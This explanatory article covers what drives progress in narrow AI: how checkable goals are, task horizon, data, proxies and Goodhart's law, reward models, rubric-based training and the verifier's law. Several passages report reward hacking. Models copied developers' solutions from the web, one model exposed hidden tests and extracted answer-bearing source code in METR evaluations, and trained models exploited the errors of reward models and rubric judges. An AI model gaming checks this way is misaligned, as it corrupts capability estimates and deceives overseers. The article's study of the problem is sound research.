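# What determines how fast narrow AI systems progress in a given domain

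## What is a narrow AI system, and what counts as progress in its domain?

A narrow AI system is a computer system competent in one domain or a few related ones, such as chess, driving or predicting protein shapes. Such systems have improved at very different speeds. Programs overtook the best human Go players about ten years ago, while AI has progressed much less in creative and strategic work. Three explanations come up repeatedly, and all follow from how these systems learn: whether people can state the goal and check results against it, how many dependent steps lie between an action and its outcome, and how much relevant data people have or can produce.

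### Narrow and general as ends of a scale

The opposite of narrow is general. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which requires breadth as well as depth. A chess program is far narrower than that, and many systems could fall between the two. *Narrow AI*, a short reference entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, places large language models (the systems behind chatbots, which learn from and produce text) somewhere in the middle, because text is a very large domain but people can handle more than text.

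Two schemes try to make the scale precise. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind proposal for grading AI by levels, separates performance from generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level of performance. The same system can therefore be general by a low standard and narrow by a high one. In the paper's table, for example, the language models of 2023 appear both as general systems at the level of an unskilled person and as narrow systems at the level of a skilled person for a few tasks, such as short essays.

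That table has only two columns for breadth, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) argue in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that this is too coarse, and use six grades, from G.0 (no ability in any domain) to G.5 (every cognitive task humans do). The systems below are DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, DeepMind's protein structure predictor AlphaFold, Waymo's self-driving car, and OpenAI's ChatGPT.

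| System | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: breadth | Morris and colleagues: breadth and performance |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | G.1, one specific task | Narrow; at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| AlphaFold | Not rated | Narrow; better than all humans |
| Waymo | G.2, a closely related set of tasks | Not rated |
| ChatGPT | G.3, several different task domains (version 3.5) | General; equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human (2023) |

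AlphaFold would presumably belong at G.1 with AlphaGo. Both ratings in the ChatGPT row are for models that OpenAI has long since replaced, but the row still shows how a general-purpose model differs from the other systems in the table. A general-purpose model is a single model trained on broad data and used for many kinds of task.

A general method can produce a narrow system. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, a single algorithm that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go with no knowledge of the games beyond their rules. Adapting earlier chess programs to any other task took a great deal of human work. But mastering three board games does not enable AlphaZero to do an unrelated task such as driving. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, written in March 2016, Miles Brundage argued that the field was getting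 better at general approaches for building narrow systems, and that this need not bring general systems much closer. For progress in any one domain, though, the general method may be all that matters, provided the domain supplies what the method needs.

### Learning from examples and learning from scores

In supervised learning, the developer supplies example pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), … (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is an input and each y is the right answer to it. Training adjusts the system until its own answers are close to the y's on average. The developer hopes it will then also do well on inputs outside the set. For a protein predictor, x is the protein's chain of amino acids, y is the measured position of its atoms, and the error is the distance between predicted and measured positions. The first and largest stage of a language model's training is similar. There, x is a stretch of text and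 y is whatever comes next, so nobody has to label the text.

*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games, correctly holds that a supervised learner can never learn more than its examples provide. But a system can exceed human skill if its examples do. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that AlphaFold could reach high accuracy from supervised learning on known structures alone, and Morris and colleagues rank it above every human. Those structures came from laboratory experiments, which are far better at finding a protein's shape than a person guessing from the sequence. A system that learns Go only from the moves of amateurs has examples that are only as good as amateur play.

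In reinforcement learning, the system learns from a score instead of from right answers. It tries an action, receives a number (the reward), and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. It aims to maximize the total reward r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T over an attempt of T steps. In most games only the final position counts, so every reward is zero except the last, which is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Suppose a Go program makes 119 sound moves and one careless one, and loses. It receives a single −1, which doesn't identify the careless move. Working out which earlier steps caused a final success or failure is called the credit assignment problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that outside games the reward may also be noisy or incomplete, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) counts delayed and sparse feedback among the main difficulties of learning by trial and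 error in the real world.

Many systems learn in both ways. AlphaGo first learned from many human games and then improved by playing itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games, and Google DeepMind (2017) credited AlphaGo Zero's strength partly to not being limited by human knowledge. Developers of language models likewise train them first on text and then on scores for their outputs.

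Learning from examples requires a stock of data with good answers attached. Learning from scores doesn't, because the system generates its own experience, but it requires a goal that yields a score, an environment that allows a very large number of attempts, and a link between each action and its result that is short or clear enough to learn from. In *Verifiability*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says the environment for this kind of practice has to be resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that many attempts are possible; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score each one. Go meets all three conditions because a program can follow its rules exactly and play out any game. Such a program is a simulator, which imitates a domain closely enough to produce practice data or test outputs. Medicine has no simulator that exact, and each real attempt involves a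 patient.

### Terms that are easy to run together

Goal specification means turning what people want into a rule, a measure or a learned judgement that scores outputs. What people want is often hard to measure, so developers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it, such as clicks for a reader's interest. Evaluability is how quickly, cheaply and reliably someone can check an output against the goal; many authors call this "verifiability". A verifier is any procedure that checks outputs and returns a verdict or a score, such as a proof checker, a set of software tests or a panel of readers. If the check is automatic and its result serves as the training score, researchers call that score a verifiable reward.

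Karpathy also distinguishes what people can specify from what they can verify, but by "specify" he means writing out the procedure for a task, whereas goal specification means stating the task's aim. He argues that the computers of the 1980s automated tasks whose procedure a programmer could write out, such as bookkeeping, while present-day AI automates tasks whose results a machine can check. Nobody can write out the steps by which a person recognises a face, but people can still specify the goal as "give the same name that the label gives".

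Feedback delay is the time between producing an output and learning how good it was. The horizon is the number of dependent steps, or the length of work, between the start of a task and its result. The two often grow together, so it is easy to miss that delay makes feedback scarce, while a long horizon makes feedback hard to interpret even when it arrives promptly. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a novel diet of bison and broccoli, which has a short horizon but a long delay because it takes a moment to propose and years to test on a population. A game of Go that a program plays against itself has a long horizon but a short delay, since it involves hundreds of dependent moves and the result is known as soon as the computer has run through them.

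Researchers can measure horizon by counting the steps in a task or by timing how long people take to do it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest roughly gauging how complex a goal a system can handle by the length of the plan a task requires, relative to the effort a human would need. The 50% time horizon is one such measure. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

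Data availability is how much relevant data people already have or can feasibly produce. Protein structures show how it differs from evaluability. Finding a single structure by experiment takes months to years, according to Jumper and colleagues, so checking a new prediction is slow. But laboratories had already determined around 100,000 structures, which was enough to learn from. A newly invented board game has no records of play, but checking a result is instant and perfectly reliable. How much more data would help is a separate question, which researchers study using scaling laws, fitted curves that relate a model's error to its data, size or computing power.

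### Stating a goal and checking a result

A goal can be easy to state but hard to check, or hard to state but easy to check, so it helps to classify tasks by both. The classifications here are based on reasoning about the tasks, not on measurement.

| | Result easy to check | Result hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal easy to state** | Winning a game of Go | A drug that lowers mortality |
| **Goal hard to state** | A funny joke | A good national strategy |

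In Go, the rules define a win, and the result is known as soon as the game ends. A drug meant to prevent deaths also has a simple goal, which is fewer deaths among people who take it than among similar people who don't. But to find out whether the drug meets that goal, researchers have to follow many patients, perhaps for years. This makes it tempting to measure a proxy that gives results sooner, such as blood pressure, which may not track survival.

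No one could write down a rule for what makes a joke good, but a listener can judge one in seconds. Listeners are flawed verifiers, because they disagree and get bored, and each judgment takes some of a person's attention. The first item on Wei's list of what makes a task easy to train on is that everyone agrees what a good solution is. Jokes fail that test but easily pass the one for speed.

Citizens disagree about what a national strategy is for, and its consequences take decades to appear. It also fails Karpathy's condition that practice be resettable, because a country cannot go back to the start and try another option. Karpathy lists creative and strategic tasks together among those that lag. Judging by the grid, they probably lag for different reasons, and AI should improve at humour sooner, because a developer can collect a million verdicts on jokes but not even a hundred on grand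 strategies.

Tasks can also move between cells. Wei points out that work done in advance can make a task easier to check. For example, once somebody has written thorough tests for a programming problem, every later solution takes seconds to grade. A domain also rarely fits in one cell. In software, a test can check whether a program returns the right number, but judging whether the product was worth building is closer to strategy.

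### Three meanings of progress

A claim that AI is advancing quickly in some domain may mean that scores on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule) are going up, that people who use the systems get better results, or that the systems have become good enough to rely on. AlphaFold is a useful case because there is some evidence on all three.

The benchmark was CASP, a contest held every two years in which entrants predict protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet made public. In the 2020 round, AlphaFold's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångström, against 2.8 for the next best method; a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångström wide. Contest scores do not always carry over to other proteins, so Jumper and colleagues also tested the system on 3,144 protein chains that entered the public database after its training data ended. The median error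 there was 1.46 ångström, on a harder measure that covered whole chains and so also counted mistakes in how the parts of a protein pack together.

In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) note that decades of experiments had covered 17% of the residues (individual amino acids) in human proteins, and they used AlphaFold to extend this coverage considerably. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, wrote that the system had already sped up work in many areas of chemistry, biology and medicine. This is a cell biologist's judgement in an essay marking a scientific prize, and is weaker evidence than a blind test.

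People need more than good average performance to rely on a system, and how much more depends on the domain. A biologist can tolerate some wrong predictions if it is clear which ones to distrust. AlphaFold gives a confidence estimate for each residue, and across 10,795 chains the correlation between confidence and actual accuracy was 0.76, which is high enough to guide a user but too low to make all checking unnecessary. Driving requires greater reliability. On the scale of autonomy that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt from the car industry, a system with partial autonomy needs a person ready to take over at any moment, while one with high autonomy, where they place Waymo, does everything itself in certain circumstances. A car could drive very well on average and still be limited to partial autonomy because of rare failures.

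There are two possible reasons why a system might score well on benchmarks but be little used. The system may be able to do the work, but law, cost or custom limits its use. This is why Morris and colleagues want to grade AI on capability rather than deployment. Or the benchmark may have measured the wrong thing. They also warn that metrics that are easy to automate can miss the skills people value. The successor to their paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), still finds that existing tests leave out much of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

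A rising score can also reflect increased spending. Brundage noted that more hardware alone raised AlphaGo's Elo rating (the standard measure of playing strength) from about 2200 to well over 3000, roughly from amateur to professional. The smallest version ran on 48 ordinary processors and one graphics chip, and the largest ran on 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips. He recommended adjusting for hardware, data and human effort before calling any result a leap. These adjustments matter even more when comparing domains, because their budgets and teams differ enormously.

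The record is also biased toward domains where answers are easy to check, and no such adjustment removes this bias. Wei observes that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have answers that are quick to check and that everyone agrees on, since a benchmark without these properties would struggle to catch on. A domain where checking is hard will therefore have few good benchmarks, which makes it difficult to tell slow progress from progress that nobody has measured.

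## How is a goal turned into a score a machine can learn from?

A learning system improves by raising a score, so developers have to express the goal as one. They can write a rule that computes the score, measure something that correlates with the goal, or train a second model to judge the outputs. These methods overlap, since a set of software tests is a written rule and also an indirect measure of whether the software is useful, but they tend to go wrong in different ways.

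### Written rules

The simplest scoring rule compares the model's output with a known answer. For a maths problem, the score is 1 if the model's answer matches the correct one and 0 if it doesn't. This is called a verifiable reward. The result of a game of Go is also a verifiable reward, and it captures the entire goal, which is to win.

Software tests capture less of the goal. One real request was for a function that cuts a piece out of a string of characters without splitting an emoji in half. The developer who originally wrote it also wrote 26 tests for it. One checks that cutting "hello" from position 0 to position 3 gives "hel", and another checks that an empty string gives an empty string. But the project also needs readable code with documentation and tests of its own, and none of the 26 tests checks for those.

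That request is one of 18 tasks in METR's *Research Update* (2025), which compares automatic tests with human judgement. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, took the tasks from two large open-source projects, whose developers had taken 20 minutes to four hours on each. It gave the tasks to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and kept the developers' tests hidden. The model's code passed all the tests on 38% of attempts, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR staff then read 15 of the submissions as a project's reviewers would, and found none that the project could merge (add to its code) without changes.

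Four of those 15 had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting or similar conventions, and one didn't do the core job properly. Staff estimated that the passing submissions needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on the whole task.

Four submissions are very few, and the people who judged them did not run the projects. METR (2026) addressed both problems by paying four active maintainers of three projects to review 296 AI-written changes, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems that automatic tests grade. The maintainers' own judgments were noisy, since they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had already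 merged. Even after adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The success rate was about 24 percentage points higher when judged by tests than by maintainers.

The models in that study had one attempt each and, unlike human contributors, couldn't respond to a reviewer's comments. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. So the study is better evidence of what the tests leave out than of what the models can't do.

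A capable system may also find ways to raise its score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In several runs of the 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the human developer's solution on the web, and METR discarded those runs. The problem was much larger in June 2026, when METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected such cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and its estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored those attempts.

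| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The highest is nearly seven working weeks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, it concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing systems. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

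The tasks and the model's outputs were the same in all three rows, but the highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest. If a developer used such tests as a training reward and nobody checked for cheating, each successful exploit would earn the full score, and training would make such exploits more common.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is useful only while it rises and falls with the goal, and that correlation tends to weaken once a system starts to maximize the proxy. This is known as Goodhart's law.

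Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through the simplest case. Let X be the true value of an output, and let the proxy be X + Z, where Z is an error that has nothing to do with X. Suppose that both follow a bell curve centred on zero. Then among all outputs with a proxy score of p, the average true value is

p × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)),

where Var, the variance, measures how widely each quantity is spread. If X and Z are equally spread, an output that scores 4 is worth 2 on average. If the variance of the errors is three times as large, it is worth only 1. Picking the highest score selects partly for quality and partly for a lucky error, so the winner is nearly always worse than its score suggests.

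In this simple case, pushing the proxy up still pushes the true value up, but more slowly. The true value falls only if the errors behave differently at the extremes. A proxy that is fine for a weak optimiser can then be useless for a strong one. For example, a news site might choose headlines by clicks because it wants to interest its readers. If its editors write ten headlines, the most-clicked one is probably among the more interesting. But if a program generates ten million, the most-clicked one is probably misleading, because some misleading headlines attract enormous numbers of clicks and such a wide search will find them.

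A proxy can also fail without a wide search, if it relates to the goal differently for different people. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. The algorithm predicted each patient's future health-care costs. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, patients who scored in the 97th percentile or above were automatically identified for the programme, and doctors helped decide about those from the 55th to the 96th.

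The researchers could derive the risk scores from insurance claims and see from medical records how ill people actually were. According to the health-care foundation NIHCM, the data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, and the team compared the two groups' chronic conditions and biomarkers (measurements such as blood tests) at each level of the score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Because of unequal access to care, health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so the algorithm scored Black patients as less needy. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

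More data or a stronger model would have matched the spending pattern more closely without fixing the bias, because the algorithm already predicted costs equally well for both groups, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out. When the researchers retrained the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost instead, they cut the bias by 84%, HealthExec reported.

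Morse reports in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* that Optum, the company behind the algorithm, called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems use many kinds of data besides cost to select patients. That is a fair point about the final decisions, but it doesn't fix the flaw in the score. A more serious limit is that the findings come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes.

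### Reward models

People can recognise a helpful answer or a good summary without having a rule for it. A reward model learns to predict which of two answers people will prefer. The procedure has four steps.

1. A language model, which has already learned from text and from examples of good answers, produces two answers to the same prompt.
2. A person marks the better answer.
3. Developers take another language model and replace its usual output, a prediction of the next piece of text, with a single number r. They train it on many marked pairs so that the preferred answer in each pair tends to get the higher number.
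4. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Step 3 needs a link between scores and choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to about 73% if A scores 1 higher and about 95% if A scores 3 higher. Only the difference between the scores matters. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula gives high probability to the choices people made. A simpler alternative to step 4 is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

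The reward model is itself a proxy, and in 2022 Gao and colleagues measured how quickly it becomes unreliable under optimisation. They needed far more labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised a language model against each small model separately, and scored the results with the large one. As optimisation went on, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, flattened out and then fell. The simple case of independent, bell-curve errors cannot produce this pattern.

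For best-of-n sampling, the true gain followed

R = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the outputs have moved from those of the original model. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The coefficient α is how fast the true score rises at first, and β is how fast the reward model's errors eat into the gain. The curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β, so halving β doubles the best result a developer can get. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested it at values up to 60,000, which makes it more than a curve drawn through existing points. Larger reward models gave higher true scores. So did more comparisons, but with fewer than about 2,000 of them the reward models were hardly better than chance.

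Those experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation, and they did not produce a clean rule for how the gain depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. The best achievable gain over the starting model grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit the developer sets on how far the model may move from its starting point. Whichever of the two is smaller holds back the result. If K is too small, the developer wastes information in the comparisons, and if it is too large, the model starts to exploit the reward model's errors. Aouad and colleagues derived the rule for a simplified setting and then tested it with up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter judge, and it accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

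Because of the logarithm, progress by this route requires a lot of data. On a simple reading of the formula, when comparisons are the bottleneck, doubling the gain means raising their number to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion. This applies to the gain over a fixed starting model, so a developer who begins with a better model can still get further. Both studies also use another model's judgments as the ground truth, so they measure how much a reward model differs from its labeller but cannot detect cases where the labeller labels the wrong answer as better.

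### Rubrics

A reward model outputs a score without an explanation. With a rubric, developers split the judgement into a checklist, and a language model checks each item. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes methods that apply one fixed list of principles to every prompt, while others use a new list for each prompt. In the simplest scoring scheme, used in *RubricArmor* (2026), the reward is the share of criteria that the answer meets.

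*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics to train a small language model on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. For each question, a stronger model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. The small model then wrote 16 answers to the question, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judged which criteria each answer met. An answer's score was the total weight of the criteria it met divided by the total weight of all the criteria, with weights of 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. Reinforcement learning then favoured the answers with higher scores.

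Suppose a question about chest pain has one criterion of each kind, and the essential one is telling the person to call an ambulance. An answer that meets everything except the optional criterion scores 2.6/2.9, or about 0.90. An answer that never mentions an ambulance but meets the other three scores 1.9/2.9, or about 0.66, even though its advice is dangerous. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this as an opening for reward hacking, because a model can make up for missing a critical point by meeting easier criteria. One alternative is to group several criteria into a single item that counts only if the answer meets all of them.

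Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the full rubric and asking for one mark from 1 to 10, and this version did best. They compared it with a model trained on marks the judge gave without a rubric. The rubric version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a test of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The smaller gain is arguably the better evidence, because GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, whereas GPT-4o-mini applied the physicians' criteria on HealthBench and had also supplied the training scores.

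The rubric's quality mattered a good deal. In a further experiment on HealthBench, models that learned from rubrics based on reference answers scored 35.9%, about the same as with human-written rubrics (34.8%). The score was 32.0% when the rubric-writing model had no reference answer, and 23.9% with neither a rubric nor a reference answer. A generic list applied to every question, with items such as "response is concise", also did worse than rubrics written for each question. So a language model can write the rubrics, but much of their value comes from a good answer that someone has already produced.

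A later experiment from the same company, Scale AI, gives reason to distrust GPT-4o-mini as a judge. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B deciding which criteria an answer met. They then had a panel of three leading models from different companies grade the same answers against the same rubrics. Their main measure is the share (by weight) of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three panel members rejected.

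| Mahmoud and colleagues' results | GPT-4o-mini as training judge | GPT-OSS-120B as training judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 83% in medicine, 76% in science | 92% in both |
| New credit the panel unanimously rejected, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credit the panel unanimously rejected, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
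| Change in overall quality on a 7-point scale, judged without a rubric | −2.26 in medicine, −1.65 in science | −0.95 in medicine, −0.31 in science |

A judge that disagrees with the panel on only about one criterion in six can still mislead training, because reinforcement learning reinforces whatever earns credit, whether or not the credit is deserved. By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, about two-thirds of the new credit was undeserved by the panel's standard. HealthBench scores from the same run peaked at training step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, scores were still improving when training ended.

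Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. They passed answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, credited claims that were implied but never stated, and accepted the right general topic in place of the specific point. The similarity suggests that these errors come from checking text against criteria in general, and that a better judge will make fewer of each kind but still make some.

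The last row of the table shows a separate fault, which lies in the rubric. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics. Without a rubric, the same three models preferred the original, untrained model's answers on 78.4%. Training had raised the answers' score for completeness by 1.07 points out of 7, but lowered their scores for factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

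Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what rubrics contain. About 90% of the weight in their rubrics rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% penalised faults. Listing what a good medical answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. A model can therefore score higher by writing longer answers with more claims, and the number of incorrect claims also rose as training progressed. This evidence is correlational and comes from a single training run per combination of judge and subject. The panel also consists of language models, though its agreement with human experts was in the same range as the experts' agreement with one another.

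Smaller pieces of evidence support the same conclusion. In *Autorubric* (2026), a run on 402 prompts raised the average rubric score from 0.774 to 0.825 before it declined. Criteria for style, phrasing and format improved most, while some factual ones remained unmet. The judging cost about $12 in total, which helps explain why developers use learned judges despite their faults. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a judge and could then reliably reproduce reward hacking and identify when it began. This supports the view that the judge's errors are a cause of reward hacking.

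Developers can watch for the problem with a second judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger model from a different family regrade the answers every 20 training steps, and tracks how far the training judge overrates them. Other developers update the rubric as the model changes, so that it covers new faults. Shan and Shao warn that when the rubric and the model change together, the criteria can drift away from what people originally meant.

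### Goals that nobody can write down

A system can learn a goal even if nobody can write the goal down. Nobody has a formula for a good summary or a helpful reply, yet developers had used reward models to train language models for both before Gao and colleagues began their study. Rubric training improved a small model's answers to open medical questions, and the gains carried over to a science test with an answer key. In METR's 2025 study, every submission failed human review, but reviewers saw the model make decent though incomplete progress on documentation and code quality, which the tests did not measure.

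The weaker claim that the judge's errors limit what training can achieve holds up much better. A system keeps improving only while higher scores go with better outputs, and the training score doesn't show when that stops being true. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with GPT-4o-mini, the training score was highest at or near the end, long after the panel's score had peaked. They found one warning sign that needs no second judge. They showed the trained model the rubric, collected its answers, and measured how likely it would have been to give those answers without seeing the rubric. In every run, this likelihood peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score.

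Replacing GPT-4o-mini with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge more than halved the loss of overall quality in both subjects. Judges should keep improving as language models do, so the faults of any particular judge may not be permanent. In 2025 METR left open how well language models could replace automatic checks on messier work, and the later experiments suggest that they can partly do so. But a stronger judge costs more to run, and applying a rubric more accurately does not add criteria that its writer left out.

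The ceiling also depends on how well people can recognise good work. A reward model learns from people's choices, and the best rubrics in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments drew on reference answers or human authors. Most careful readers can tell a good summary from a bad one, and a doctor can do the same for medical advice. If people were asked to compare two national strategies, many of their answers would be guesses, and a reward model trained on those answers would learn which strategies sound convincing to them.

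## How does the ease of checking answers affect progress?

In 2025 Wei proposed that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, a claim he called the verifier's law. He also predicted that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify.

### The verifier's law

Checking an answer can take much less work than finding it. A sudoku may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. But checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. A system that learns by trial and error needs every attempt checked, so practising sudoku takes far less work than practising essay-writing.

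Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable for training purposes. The table applies them to two of his examples. He says the packing problem has all five. The diet ratings are inferences from what a diet trial involves.

| Property | Fit 11 equal hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon | Find a diet that makes a population healthier |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes. A smaller outer hexagon is better. | Partly. People weigh long life, fitness and enjoyment differently. |
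| Fast: a check takes seconds | Yes. A program looks for overlaps and measures one side. | No. The benefits take years to show. |
| Scalable: many checks can run at once | Yes. Computers can check thousands of packings in parallel. | Barely. Every diet needs its own group of volunteers. |
| Low noise: the verdict closely tracks quality | Yes, apart from rounding errors. | No. Volunteers stray from the diet and differ in other ways. |
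| Continuous reward: solutions can be ranked, not just passed or failed | Yes. The side length ranks any two packings. | Partly. Ranking two similar diets would take a huge trial. |

The speed and scale of checking determine how many verdicts a system gets. If a check takes one second, a thousand computers can deliver 86 million verdicts a day, while a five-year trial of ten diets delivers ten in total. Noise and disagreement make each verdict less reliable, and a pass-or-fail verdict carries less information than a ranking. Wei argues that the law holds because neural networks learn most when they can take many training steps with a lot of signal in each. He thinks this is also why progress has been so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one.

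People can easily overestimate how much a check covers, and Wei may do so himself. He says that a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, while any layperson can quickly verify that it works. A layperson can see that the photos load, but not whether the site leaks passwords or would crash with a million users.

### Practice with an automatic checker

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training with verifiable rewards in unusual detail. To make DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the company took a language model trained only on web pages and e-books, and trained it further on maths, coding and logic questions without showing it any worked solutions. Each training step went as follows.

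1. The model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions.
2. A program scored every attempt. For maths, it compared the final answer with the correct one. For competition coding, it ran the code against a set of tests. Attempts also earned a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format.
3. The training algorithm compared each attempt with the other 15 at the same question.
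4. It then adjusted the model to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely, with limits on how far one update could move the model.

The comparison in step 3 uses the formula

A = (r − mean) / (standard deviation),

where r is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards. Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1, the others earn 0, and all have the right format. Each correct attempt then gets A = +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, it gets +3.87 and the others get −0.26, so a rare success changes the model more than a common one.

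Training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts at roughly 200,000 different questions. A person marking one attempt a minute would need more than 40 working years.

During training, the score of DeepSeek's model on AIME 2024, an American maths contest with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human contestant. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each question raised it to 86.7%. The checker tested only the final answer and the format, so the model could develop its own way of reasoning. Its answers grew much longer, and it increasingly rechecked its steps and tried alternatives. Some of the improvement came from doubling the maximum length of an attempt after step 8,200, when accuracy jumped.

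The gains were much smaller on qualities that the automatic checks didn't measure. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and it won only 24.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models answer general requests. DeepSeek then built the final model, R1, using automatic checks, reward models and examples of good conversation. R1 won 87.6% of the comparisons, but its AIME score was only two points higher than R1-Zero's. DeepSeek had seen models exploit learned reward models, so it didn't use them to reward maths and coding, and it used preference rewards only in the last 400 steps of R1's training.

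Coding gives a closer comparison, because contest problems and software projects both come with automatic tests. R1 did better than 96% of human competitors on the contest site Codeforces. On software engineering, it was not much better than DeepSeek's previous model. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this to slow evaluations, which had limited the company's use of reinforcement learning on such tasks. The law predicts this result, but software projects are also longer and messier than contest problems, so slow checks may not be the only reason.

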